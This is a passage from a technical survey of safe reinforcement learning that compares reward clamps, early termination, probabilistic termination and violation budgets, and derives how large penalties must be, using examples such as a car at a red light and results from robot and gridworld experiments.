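A badly written rule also does more damage when it can cancel all other rewards. Some of the formulas in Adalat and Belardinelli's appendix would do this if a program applied the definitions literally. One of the true-or-false formulas for Taxi, a task about picking up and delivering a passenger, is G(drop-off ∧ ¬passenger) with weight −50. It is clearly meant to punish a drop-off with nobody on board, but it is true only if the taxi makes such a drop-off at *every* step, so an ordinary first move makes it false. Because the formula contains no until operator, it counts as a safety objective, and the clamp would cut off all rewards from the first step.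 The graded version puts an F in front of the G, which takes the formula out of the safety class, and the taxi loses 50 only on the steps where it makes the mistake.

In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot has to walk upright at a steady speed. The formula G smooth is 0 whenever the horizontal speed reading is more than 0.1 away from its target of 0.12. A robot starting from a standstill has a reading of 0, so it violates the rule before it can take a step. Steady walking is a preference about the whole run, so permanently clamping the reward after one violation is unsuitable. The paper does not discuss either case.

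### Why the agent must know that it has broken the rule

After a violation, clamping changes the reward for the same action in the same place. Unless the agent's state includes a violation flag, the reward depends on something the agent cannot observe, and the decision problem is no longer Markov.

Suppose the light in our example is green at step 8 on some trips. A car past the light at step 9 may have crossed legally or run a red, with the same position and time in both cases. With ζ = −1, the total reward over the remaining 12 steps is 12 if the car crossed on green and −12 if it crossed on red. Without a flag for the violation, the agent keeps one value estimate for both cases. If a fraction $f$ of its visits to this state followed a violation, the estimate settles at 12(1 − 2$f$).

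This error travels back to the decision at the light. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, rates an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. For running the red light, that gives

$$-1 + 12(1 - 2f) = 11 - 24f,$$

while waiting is worth 9. As long as violations are common, the agent learns to wait. But the more reliably it waits, the smaller $f$ becomes, and once fewer than one visit in twelve follows a violation, running the light looks better again. The agent cannot settle on obeying the rule, because its own good behaviour erases the evidence against breaking it. With a flag, the two kinds of visit have separate estimates and running the light is worth −1 − 12 = −13, however rarely it happens. An algorithm that credits each action with the full rewards-to-go that followed it would also arrive at −13 here, though it would still misjudge the car's situation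 after the light.

The usual remedy is to let the agent learn on the product of environment and monitor, whose states are pairs $(q, s)$ of a monitor state $q$ and an environment state $s$. The environment state changes with its usual probabilities, and the monitor state follows from the monitor's input. Adalat and Belardinelli prove, by adapting earlier results, that a policy that depends only on the current pair can do as well as one that uses the whole history.

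The definition needs a correction before the proof applies to the graded monitor. As printed, $q$ does not include the registers, and the graded monitor moves from one $q$ to the next without reading any input. So $q$ only records roughly how far the monitor has advanced, and two cars with different records at the red light have the same $q$. The registers record the violation, so the pair has to include them. The true-or-false monitor doesn't have this problem, because its moves between states depend on its input.

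With the graded monitor, the agent must observe the running minimum to predict its next reward before a violation. Two carts with the same tilt but different running minima receive different rewards. After the violation, a one-bit flag is enough to predict the reward.

For true-or-false rules, the extra memory can be small. The clamp needs only one flag for any number of rules, because the reward after a violation is ζ regardless of which rule the agent broke, and that flag at most doubles the number of states. More generally, tracking formulas together can save many states. De Giacomo and colleagues construct a case with $n$ formulas in which tracking each one separately adds at least on the order of $n!$ states, while a single merged machine adds only on the order of $n$.

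### The experiments

Adalat and Belardinelli trained agents on twelve simulated tasks with three kinds of reward: a hand-written reward function (usually the one supplied with the task), a true-or-false monitor and a graded monitor. Six were grid tasks: Frozen Lake, Cliff Walking, Taxi and three of DeepMind's Safety Gridworlds, which are small worlds for studying unsafe behaviour. For these they used Q-learning with a table of states and actions, γ = 0.9 and 500 runs of 2,000 episodes each. For the other six they used proximal policy optimization, which adjusts a neural network's policy in small steps, with γ = 0.99 and ten runs per task.

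The performance measure is task completion, a score between 0 and 100 per cent that is never shown to the agent. The program computes it at the end of each episode, and the published figures are averages over all training episodes.

| Task | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cartpole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
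| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The graded monitor beat the true-or-false one in eleven tasks, which supports the paper's main claim that graded rewards help an agent learn. The hand-written reward did best in nine. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that hand-written rewards sometimes use information the agent cannot observe, whereas their monitors use only information it can observe.

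The last three rows are the Safety Gridworlds, and the hand-written reward scored highest in two of them by a wide margin. In the third, Sokoban, where the agent must not push a box somewhere it can't be retrieved, the graded monitor leads by only three points. A gap of that size is weak evidence for one reward over another, because the two monitors' scores also differ by three points in Frozen Lake, where they have the same formulas and the same true-or-false statements.

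The weights may explain the result in Island Navigation. Each dry step earns 99, and the step that reaches the goal earns 149. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the best policy for this reward is to stay dry and never reach the goal, which earns almost 990 in discounted reward at γ = 0.9. The training results are consistent with this explanation: the agents with monitors settled on a policy after 71 and 144 episodes on average, against 1,302 for the hand-written reward, but their policies were worse. A clamp at ζ = 0 deters violations only if the agent would otherwise earn positive reward. Rewarding every safe step ensures this, but it also encourages long episodes. A negative ζ would deter violations without these rewards.

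None of these figures measures the clamp's effect. The paper gives no value of ζ for any task, reports no violation rates, and does not compare the same monitor with and without the clamp. In four tasks (Acrobot, Mountain Car, Pendulum and Cliff Walking), no formula could trigger the clamp. In Cliff Walking, the cliff instead carries an ordinary reward of −25.

Conveyor Belt comes closest to a real test of the clamp. The agent has to push a vase off a moving belt before it falls and breaks, which happens within four or five steps, and the episode continues after the vase breaks. A clamp would therefore apply for most of a failed episode. Both monitors scored less than half as much as the hand-written reward. Adalat and Belardinelli say the task is difficult because the agent has little time to save the vase and, after that, can no longer earn much of the reward. The clamp may have made this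 worse, since an agent that receives the same ζ whatever it does learns nothing from the rest of the episode. But the monitors also differed from the hand-written reward in every other respect, so only a run with the clamp switched off could isolate the clamp's effect.

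## Ending the episode, absorbing penalties and violation budgets

A reward clamp lets the episode continue after a violation but gives the agent a reward of ζ at each step until the episode ends. A designer can also prevent the agent from offsetting a violation with later rewards by ending the episode, applying a penalty at every later step, cutting all later rewards by a percentage, or allowing violations only up to a fixed total.

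### Ending the episode

Simulators for walking robots often end the episode when the robot falls over. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turn this habit into a general method for constrained MDPs. Their early-terminated MDP keeps a running total $b$ of the costs in the episode. If the total exceeds the limit $d$, the agent moves to an absorbing state, which it can never leave, and receives a termination reward $r_e$:

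$$r' = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } b \le d,\\ r_e & \text{if } b > d. \end{cases}$$

For a rule that allows no violations, $d$ is 0 and the first cost ends the episode.

Taken literally, the formula gives $r_e$ at every remaining step, which makes it a reward clamp with ζ = $r_e$. The paper's algorithm instead adds $r_e$ once, to the reward for the violating step, and then ends the episode. At $r_e$ = 0, both versions give no reward after the violation, as a clamp at zero does. But the algorithm lets the agent keep the ordinary reward for the violating step, so a car that runs the red light at step 8 finishes with 8 instead of 7. This matters when the light turns red at step 19 and stays red. Waiting then returns 18 and running the light returns 19 + $r_e$, so $r_e$ has to be below −1 for waiting to be better.

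Sun and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic and the termination reward $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy in the early-terminated MDP is also the best permitted policy in the original problem. A policy that respects the limit never triggers termination, so it earns the same return in both. A policy that exceeds the limit earns what it has collected by then, plus $r_e$. Termination therefore works if the most that any policy can collect up to and including a violation, plus $r_e$, is less than the best return without a violation.

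At the early red light this difference is 16 − 8 = 8, so $r_e$ = 0 is low enough. For the delivery robot that loses 1 per step and has a return of −10 on a clean run, the difference is −10 − (−1) = −9, so $r_e$ = 0 fails, as a clamp at zero does.

In the paper's own maze, the agent also loses 0.1 per step. Episodes last 32 steps, and the agent earns 30 for every step it spends on the target. An agent that knows the way has no reason to touch the lava, but one that has not yet found the target loses 3.2 by wandering safely to the end and only 0.1 by stepping into lava at once. Sun and colleagues set $r_e$ to −10 here, which makes entering the lava worse than wandering for the whole episode. They used −1 in their other tasks, and found that lower values made agents more cautious, with less cost but also less reward.

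Termination also limits what the agent sees, because every episode stops at the edge of the unsafe region. Sun and colleagues therefore gave their learner a recurrent network that summarises its last few steps, to help it generalise to unfamiliar places. It solved the easy maze in ten runs out of ten and the hard one in eight. Constrained Policy Optimization solved the easy maze in four runs and the hard one in none, while a Lagrangian method solved them in three and one. Neither of those methods had a recurrent network, so termination may not explain the whole gap. Tests on three simulated walking robots give a cleaner comparison, because the same learners succeeded when a fall ended the episode and failed when it did not.

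The method can also save data, since the agent spends no time exploring after a violation. For environments without randomness, in which the agent cannot leave the unsafe states once it enters them, the paper derives a bound on the reward lost during learning. In the worst case, ignoring unsafe states reduces this loss by a factor of at least

$$\frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|S_c|$ the number of unsafe ones. With 100 states, 40 of them unsafe, the factor is about 1.6. The saving depends on the disputed premise that an agent has nothing useful to learn after a violation.

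### A penalty at every later step

An absorbing penalty of $C$ per step is a reward clamp with ζ = −$C$, and an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization uses it. Since a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in an endless episode, the reward-to-go at the violation is

$$-\frac{C}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $C$ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is −100, so a penalty of 1 per step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of 100 followed by the end of the episode. A designer who applies a one-off penalty of 100 at every step instead raises the discounted total to 10,000, perhaps without noticing.

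The total penalty also depends on γ. With $C$ fixed, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the total from −100 to −1,000. The value of a steady per-step reward also grows tenfold, so the penalty stays the same size relative to ordinary driving rewards, but it becomes ten times as large relative to a one-time reward such as a delivery bonus.

If the episode does end, with $N$ steps left at the violation, the stream is worth only

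$$-C\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $C$ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties total about −63 with 100 steps left, −12 with the 13 steps that remain at the early red light, and −1 on the last step. A single penalty of 100 is the same size at every step. Designers who want late violations penalized as heavily as early ones should therefore apply one fixed penalty and end the episode.

The two versions also differ during learning. An algorithm such as Q-learning updates its estimate for a state using its estimate for the next state, so it learns the value of a stream of penalties gradually. If the estimate starts at 0 and each update replaces it completely, it reaches −63 after 100 updates. With a single penalty and a terminal state, the first update already gives −100.

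### Ending the episode with some probability

Immediate termination works badly when an untrained agent breaks some rule at almost every step. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) faced this problem with a four-legged robot that had more than 60 limits on its joints, feet and posture. In their method, Constraints as Terminations (*CaT*), a violation ends the agent's rewards only with a probability δ that depends on how serious the violation is.

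With probability δ the agent receives nothing from this step on, and with probability 1 − δ it receives the usual reward-to-go. Its expected reward-to-go is therefore

$$(1-\delta_t)\,(r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}).$$

A violation reduces the agent's rewards from that step on by a fraction δ. After two violations with δ = 0.5, the agent receives a quarter of its later rewards. The program multiplies the current reward by 1 − δ and passes δ to the learning algorithm in place of the usual 0 or 1 that indicates whether the episode has ended. It does this without drawing a random number or resetting the simulator.

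In the red-light example, running the early light now returns 7 + 13(1 − δ), which is less than 16 if δ exceeds 4/13, or about 0.31. As with a clamp at zero, this threshold doesn't change if every reward is 100 times as large. But running the late light returns 18 + 2(1 − δ), so running beats waiting whenever δ is below 1. Negative rewards are a problem here too, because a violation with δ = 0.5 halves the delivery robot's future losses. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative and suggest adding a constant to each one if necessary, but this can encourage the agent to delay finishing tasks that end on success.

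Unlike a clamp, the method needs no violation flag. A past violation scales all later rewards by the same factor, so it does not change which later action is best.

The robot's termination probability comes from the worst of its current violations:

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max} \min\!\left(1, \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\right).$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a moving average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability the designer allows for that limit. Suppose the robot exceeds its torque limit of 3 newton metres by 1, the largest recent excess is 2, and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125, and ten such steps in a row reduce later rewards to about 26 per cent of their value. As the robot improves, the largest recent excess shrinks, so the same violation is penalised more. Because δ depends only on the worst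 violation, breaking several limits at once may bring no larger a penalty than breaking one.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for hard foot impacts. For the other limits, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Across four training runs in simulation on flat ground, the robot earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. With another constrained method, it earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8 per cent of the time. When $p_i^{\max}$ was 1 for every limit, the robot learned nothing and earned a reward of 0.

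A version meant to imitate early termination also scored 0, which shows that ending all rewards at the first violation can make learning impossible. This version did not fully test Sun and colleagues' method, because it only changed the formula for δ and left out their recurrent network and negative $r_e$.

The researchers then tested the trained policies on a real Solo-12 robot. They had it climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk a slope and mount a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts and violated the torque constraint 0.5 per cent of the time. When they expressed the walking task as a constraint too, success rose to 91 per cent and torque violations to 1.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from the sideways stairs, where success rose from 42.5 to 85 per cent. When they applied the rules for walking style on all terrain, rather than only on flat ground,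 success fell to 34 per cent, because a robot cannot climb a platform while keeping its body level.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that the best policy under this method will generally keep some violations if their reward exceeds the expected loss from termination. The car does this when δ is below 0.31. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), on spacecraft that catch tumbling objects, maintains that good behaviour elsewhere in the episode cannot offset a hard impact, because the method judges every step separately. That holds only if δ is 1. At δ = 0.2, running the light returns 17.4, and the reward from later driving more than offsets the violation.

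According to the spacecraft paper, each limit has a single scale for the whole task. If the excess is 10 during contact with the target and 0.1 in a quieter phase, the violation in the quieter phase receives only a hundredth of the maximum probability.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces 1 − δ with a smooth factor, $\exp(-\lambda \sum_i c_i)$. Simultaneous violations add up, but the factor never reaches zero. These methods suit limits that a robot may exceed briefly, such as joint torque, better than rules it must never break.

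### A budget in the agent's state

Some rules allow a fixed total of violations per episode, and the agent then has to know how much of this budget is left. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) proves this with an example. An agent can go left, which earns a reward, causes one unit of damage and returns it to the same place, or right, which ends the episode. With a budget of three units, the best policy is to go left three times and then right. A policy that ignores the remaining budget must use the same action probabilities on every visit. If it goes left with any probability above zero, it could do so four times and exceed the budget, so the only safe choice is always to go right.

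Castellano and colleagues also calculate the smallest budget $k_*$ that guarantees safety after each action:

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s'} \left[ \text{damage}(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a') \right].$$

The maximum covers every possible next state, however unlikely, and damage is 1 if the move can cause damage and 0 otherwise. An agent with a remaining budget of $k$ may take only actions with $k_* \le k$. With a budget of zero, a state in which every action has $k_* > 0$ is unsafe even if no damage has occurred yet. The calculation requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are.

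Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, combine a budget with a penalty. The agent observes the ordinary state $s$ and the remaining budget $z$, which starts at $d$. After a step with safety cost $l$, the budget becomes

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_l},$$

where $\gamma_l$ is the discount factor for safety costs. In the experiments $\gamma_l$ is 1, so the program simply subtracts each cost. While $z$ is zero or more, the agent receives its ordinary reward. Once $z$ is negative, it receives −$n$ at every step, and since costs are never negative, it cannot refill the budget. This is a reward clamp with ζ = −$n$ that starts when the budget runs out. In the paper's formula the reward depends on the budget *before* the action, so the penalty starts one step late and an overspend on the last step goes unpunished.

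With an infinite penalty, any policy that might overspend has an infinitely bad expected return, so if some policy has a finite return, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues prove that as $n$ grows, the best achievable value approaches the value for the infinite penalty. This convergence does not guarantee that any particular finite $n$ is safe. Suppose an action gains 5 but has probability $p$ of overspending at once, in an endless episode with γ = 0.99. The expected penalty is 100$np$. Ignoring the lost rewards, taking the risk lowers the expected return only when $n$ exceeds 0.05/$p$. This threshold is 50 when the risk is one in a thousand and 50,000 when it is one in a million.

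Very large penalties can disrupt training. In a simulated double pendulum task with a budget of 40, the average task score rose from 75 at $n$ = 0 to 84 at $n$ = 1,000, then fell to 76 at $n$ = 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute the drop to numerical problems, because ordinary rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1. At least 95 per cent of test runs stayed within the budget at every setting they tabulated, including $n$ = 0, which clamps the reward at zero. That clamp was enough here because balancing the pendulum earns positive rewards, which an agent loses when it exceeds the budget.

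Hiding the budget from the agent made it much too cautious in the double pendulum task, so it left part of the budget unused and did the task worse. Hiding the budget made little difference in a simpler pendulum task, because every episode started from nearly the same position and used up the budget in much the same way.

A Safety Gym task, in which a robot has to get around a hazard to reach a goal, shows how a budget differs from a limit on the average. The budget was 20 per episode. During training, a Lagrangian method had an average cost of 19.2, but at least one episode in ten had a cost of 52 or more. With Sauté, the average was 0.19, and at least 99 per cent of episodes had no cost. Sauté's strict rule lowered the task score only slightly, to 2.77 from the Lagrangian method's 2.96, although the agent hardly used its budget.

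A single policy can work for several budgets, because the budget $d$ is just the starting value of a state variable. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only with a budget of 60.

Sometimes no budget is necessary. In three tasks that allowed some cost, Sun and colleagues ended the episode at the first cost. In the car task, this gave more reward and less cost than letting the agent track its budget. But they describe a case where this method must fail. An agent starts inside a ring of hazards, the goal is outside, and the rules permit one crossing. If every episode ends at the ring, the agent never learns what to do beyond it.

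### Changing the budget during training

Sauté does not prevent violations while the agent is still learning. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues try to reduce them with Simmer, which starts with a small budget and raises it in stages (*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, 2022). One version uses a feedback controller that lowers the budget when the measured cost is too high, and the other learns from experience when to raise or lower it. In the pendulum task, both versions reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit, apart from an initial burst of violations.

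On six Safety Gym tasks, the researchers added a schedule called Simmer to a Lagrangian method, raising the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. When a point robot had to reach a goal, the schedule reduced the cost over the whole of training by 29 per cent, from 2.51 to 1.77 per hundred steps. Final returns were similar, at 25.2 with the schedule and 26.2 without. The reduction probably came mainly from the lower budgets used for most of training. If the four budgets applied for equal periods, they averaged 17.5, which is 30 per cent below 25. Using lower budgets is still useful if the agent learns the task just as well.

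### Budgets since 2025

Later work applies budgets in other settings. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) tracks the remaining safety budget while a language model writes, treating each new piece of text as an action that may use some of the budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the budget to the state for agents that learn from recorded data, and identifies the combinations of state and budget from which the agent can stay within its limit.

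*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that Sauté's requirement of safety with probability 1 is a poor fit for dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of values behind most reinforcement learning. One difficulty is that if random events can push every policy over the budget, an infinite penalty makes all policies equally bad, so the agent has no reason to prefer a small risk to a large one.

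Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid infinite penalties in problems that run without end and limit the long-run average cost. Their extra state variable $z$ rises when the agent violates the limit and falls when it does better than required. The agent receives

$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'),$$

where $z'$ is the new value of $z$. The function Φ is zero for $z$ up to 0, then curves upwards and finally becomes a straight line. Its slope has a maximum, so no single step can bring an enormous penalty. Added up over a run that starts at $z$ = 0, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the ordinary rewards minus Φ at the final $z$.

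An agent that violates the limit therefore recovers the penalty if it later compensates for the violation. A clamp is meant to prevent this recovery, but the recovery is appropriate when the limit applies to an average, because later good steps can bring the average back within the limit.

Yu and colleagues prove that both the total violation and the reward lost relative to the best permitted policy grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Running four times as long therefore about doubles the total violation and halves the average per step. The proof covers problems with finitely many states in which no mistake traps the agent permanently. In a test of 32,000 steps, repeated ten times, their method had less violation and lost less reward than the most recent competing algorithm, while the violations of two older algorithms grew in proportion to time.

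| Form | What the agent loses at the violation | Does a second violation cost anything? | What the agent must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | All later rewards, plus a single $r_e$ if it is negative | No, the episode is over | The ordinary state; also the total cost so far if the rule allows some |
| Absorbing penalty | All later rewards, plus $C$ at every step | No | A violation flag |
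| Constraints as Terminations | A share δ of all rewards still to come | Yes, a share of what is left, unless δ was 1 | The ordinary state |
| Sauté | Part of the budget; once it runs out, all later rewards, plus $n$ at every step | Yes, until the budget runs out | The remaining budget |
| Budget for average reward | A limited penalty, which later good steps can refund | Yes | The running total of violations |

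## How large a penalty must be

The designer has to choose a size for any form of penalty. In the red-light example this took one subtraction, because the car makes the wrong choice and breaks the rule in the same step. In many tasks the violation comes some time after the mistake. The agent can keep collecting rewards until then, and the delay discounts the penalty.

### Too late to brake

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates the problem with two cars approaching a pedestrian. The slower car can still stop, but the faster one will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. The faster car is in an irrecoverable state, meaning that it has not yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid doing so. A designer can usually define a violation, but identifying irrecoverable states is harder because it takes knowledge of how the car moves,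 so the method does not require it.

The car in the earlier braking example needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the pedestrian is 30 metres away, the car hits them after two seconds of full braking, still moving at 10 metres per second. If the pedestrian is 39.9 metres away, the car hits them after 3.8 seconds. At this speed, an unavoidable collision always happens within the four seconds the car needs to stop, which is 40 steps of a tenth of a second.

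Let $H$ be the largest number of ordinary rewards the agent can collect from the moment it takes an action that makes a violation inevitable until the penalty starts. The calculation below needs $H$ to be finite, so it would not work for a machine with a fault that is certain to cause an accident but could take any length of time to do so.

In a random environment, the viability kernel (the states from which an agent can stay safe forever) may be empty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a weaker definition that includes any state from which some policy stays safe for $T$ steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

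### The best unsafe return against the worst safe one

Suppose every ordinary reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the run never ends, and the agent receives a reward of −$C$ at every step from the violation on. This is a reward clamp with ζ = −$C$. Thomas and colleagues look for a $C$ that makes every fatal action worse than every safe one in any task. Their argument, for deterministic systems, has three steps.

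1. An agent that makes a violation inevitable can at best earn $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the penalties start. Its return is at most
$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$
2. An agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ at every step, so its return is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$.
3. The best unsafe return has to be lower than the worst safe one. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for $C$ gives
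$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

The paper counts the delay from the irrecoverable state rather than from the action that leads to it, which leaves out one reward. With that definition, the exponent should be $H + 1$, although the correction is negligible at $\gamma = 0.99$.

If the fatal action is itself the violation, $H$ is 0 and the condition becomes ζ < $r_{\min}$, which is the earlier rule of thumb for clamps. Each step of delay between the action and the violation makes the requirement stricter.

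The table gives the required penalty sizes for rewards between 0 and 1. It also gives two one-off penalties. The first, $C/(1-\gamma)$, is the equivalent penalty for a violation that ends the episode. The second, $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(\gamma^H(1-\gamma))$, is needed if the agent can keep earning up to 1 per step after the violation.

| γ | H | Clamp: penalty per step | Single penalty, episode ends | One-off penalty, rewards continue |
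|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.65 | 65 | 165 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 28.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 | 1,940 |

In the first row, the agent can earn a discounted reward of at most 9.6 over ten steps, and a penalty of 10.6 ten steps ahead also discounts to 9.6.

The last two columns differ by $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the most the agent could have earned after the violation. For a far-sighted agent, this is most of the required penalty. At γ = 0.99 and $H$ = 10, cutting off later rewards lowers the required penalty from 111 to 10.6. At γ = 0.9 and $H$ = 50, it lowers it only from 1,940 to 1,930, so a clamp at zero would barely help there.

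A clamp at zero satisfies the bound only if every safe step earns a positive reward. With γ = 0.99 and $H$ = 10, the lowest safe reward must be more than 9.6 per cent of the highest. Most tasks need less than this, because the bound assumes that safe behaviour earns the minimum forever while unsafe behaviour earns the maximum. The bound is useful because it doesn't require solving the task first.

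### Why short-sighted agents need huge penalties

When the reward for a violation is immediate but the penalty comes $H$ steps later, the designer has to multiply the penalty by $1/\gamma^H$ to offset discounting. This factor grows exponentially with the delay.

For the car at 20 metres per second, $H$ = 40. At γ = 0.95, which corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, the required penalty is 6.8 per step. At twice the speed, the car takes twice as long to stop, so $H$ is 80 and the required penalty is about 60. At γ = 0.99, doubling the speed raises the required penalty only from 0.5 to 1.2.

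A longer horizon can raise the required penalty as well as lower it. Massiani and colleagues calculate the exact threshold for a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, where it can stay without further loss. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per second while it falls and receives a penalty when it hits the floor. With their values, crossing the shelf takes five seconds and falling takes one. The penalty must exceed 59 if the agent's horizon is 0.2 seconds, but only 4.4 if it is one second. With a ten-second horizon, the threshold rises to 5.4 because the losses during the long drive to safety carry more weight. If the fall took five seconds instead of one, an agent with a one-second horizon would need a penalty of 295.

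The robot is already in a hopeless state when it leaves the shelf. A penalty at that moment would still have to outweigh the rewards of the fall and the negative rewards of the drive that the robot avoids, but discounting over the fall would not shrink it. For the five-second fall and a one-second horizon, a penalty of about 2 would be enough, instead of 295. Massiani and colleagues conclude more generally that if one hopeless state leads to another, the designer should penalise the first. For example, a car could lose reward when it gets too close to a pedestrian for its speed, before any collision.

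This requires a way to recognise hopeless states. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a classifier to estimate the probability that an action will lead to a violation, and subtract λ times this probability from the reward at every step. They derive a minimum for λ by assuming that the estimated risk rises linearly until the accident. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, an accident after 50 steps and a risk that starts at zero, λ must exceed about 30 if the calculation includes only penalties at risks above one half. The bound for a penalty that starts at the violation was 193. In simulated robot tasks, their method performed about as well as Thomas and colleagues' algorithm.

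If the classifier assigns some risk to safe behaviour, an early penalty reduces the agent's reward for that behaviour, and a larger λ then pushes the agent away from good safe policies as well as from accidents. A penalty applied only to actual violations avoids this problem because a safe agent never incurs it.

### Computing the penalty during training

Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), applies their bound while the agent is learning. It repeats the following cycle:

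1. The agent acts in its environment and stores what happens.
2. Several neural networks learn from the stored data to predict the next state and reward.
3. The program recalculates $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards so far.
4. Starting from stored states, the networks generate imagined runs of $H$ steps under the current policy.
5. The agent trains on a mixture of 10 per cent real and 90 per cent imagined steps. Wherever a step leads to a violation, the program sets the value of the next state to −$C$/(1 − γ).

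The imagined runs let the agent learn the consequences of a mistake without making it. They should be at least as long as the real delay between a mistake and a violation, but prediction errors accumulate over longer runs. The researchers tried runs of 5 and 10 steps and found 10 slightly better.

They tested the algorithm at γ = 0.99 on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward. An episode ended when a robot fell over or, for the cheetah, when its head touched the ground. Some of these tasks normally include a bonus for staying upright, which they removed so that the reward would not already contain the safety rule.

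Over five runs per task, SMBPO earned returns similar to or higher than those of four model-free methods, including Lagrangian ones, with a fraction of their violations. The most informative comparison is with the same algorithm at $C$ = 0, which learned about as fast but had more violations. When the researchers fixed $C$ by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower progress on the task.

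The safety proof does not cover the algorithm used in the experiments. The proof assumes that the model gives a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the agent plans for the worst state in the set. Planning for the worst state made the agent too cautious to explore, so the researchers averaged over the networks' predictions instead. An agent whose model is still poor can also have accidents that it did not foresee, whatever the value of $C$.

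### A finite threshold

Thomas and colleagues' bound makes fatal actions unattractive. Massiani and colleagues prove a stronger result: above a finite penalty threshold, the best policy under the penalised reward is also the best of the safe policies from every state in the viability kernel. They call the resulting value function a safe value function.

The threshold has the same structure as the bound above. It equals the most the agent can gain on the way to failure minus the value of the worst safe state, all divided by $\gamma^{T_f}$, where $T_f$ is the longest possible time to failure from a hopeless state.

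In theory, a penalty above the threshold can be as large as the designer likes. A safe policy never incurs it, so raising it from 100 to a million lowers the value of unsafe policies and leaves the value of safe ones unchanged. In practice, very large penalties can disrupt training.

The theorem assumes that the system has no randomness, rewards are bounded, the time to failure has an upper limit, the agent starts inside the viability kernel, and the agent knows the value of each state exactly. A neural network violates the last assumption because it generalises between similar states, so a large penalty on one side of the boundary can distort the values on the other. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case.

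The main proof also assumes that the run stops at the failure. The paper states in a remark that the result extends to failures that do not end the episode if the penalty is larger, but it leaves the calculation to the reader. The penalty must then also cover whatever the agent can still earn after the failure, which is finite because of discounting. The last column of the table above shows the worst case, an extra 100 at γ = 0.99 for rewards of up to 1. A reward clamp makes this extra amount unnecessary even though the episode continues.

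Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give an explicit figure for systems whose run continues. With $n$ states and no negative rewards, a penalty of

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)}$$

in every unsafe state is enough. The number of states takes the place of the delay $H$. If a policy always does the same thing in the same state, it either reaches a violation within $n$ steps or enters a loop without one. The theorem also yields a test of whether the task can be done safely at all: the best penalised return is zero or more if and only if a safe policy exists.

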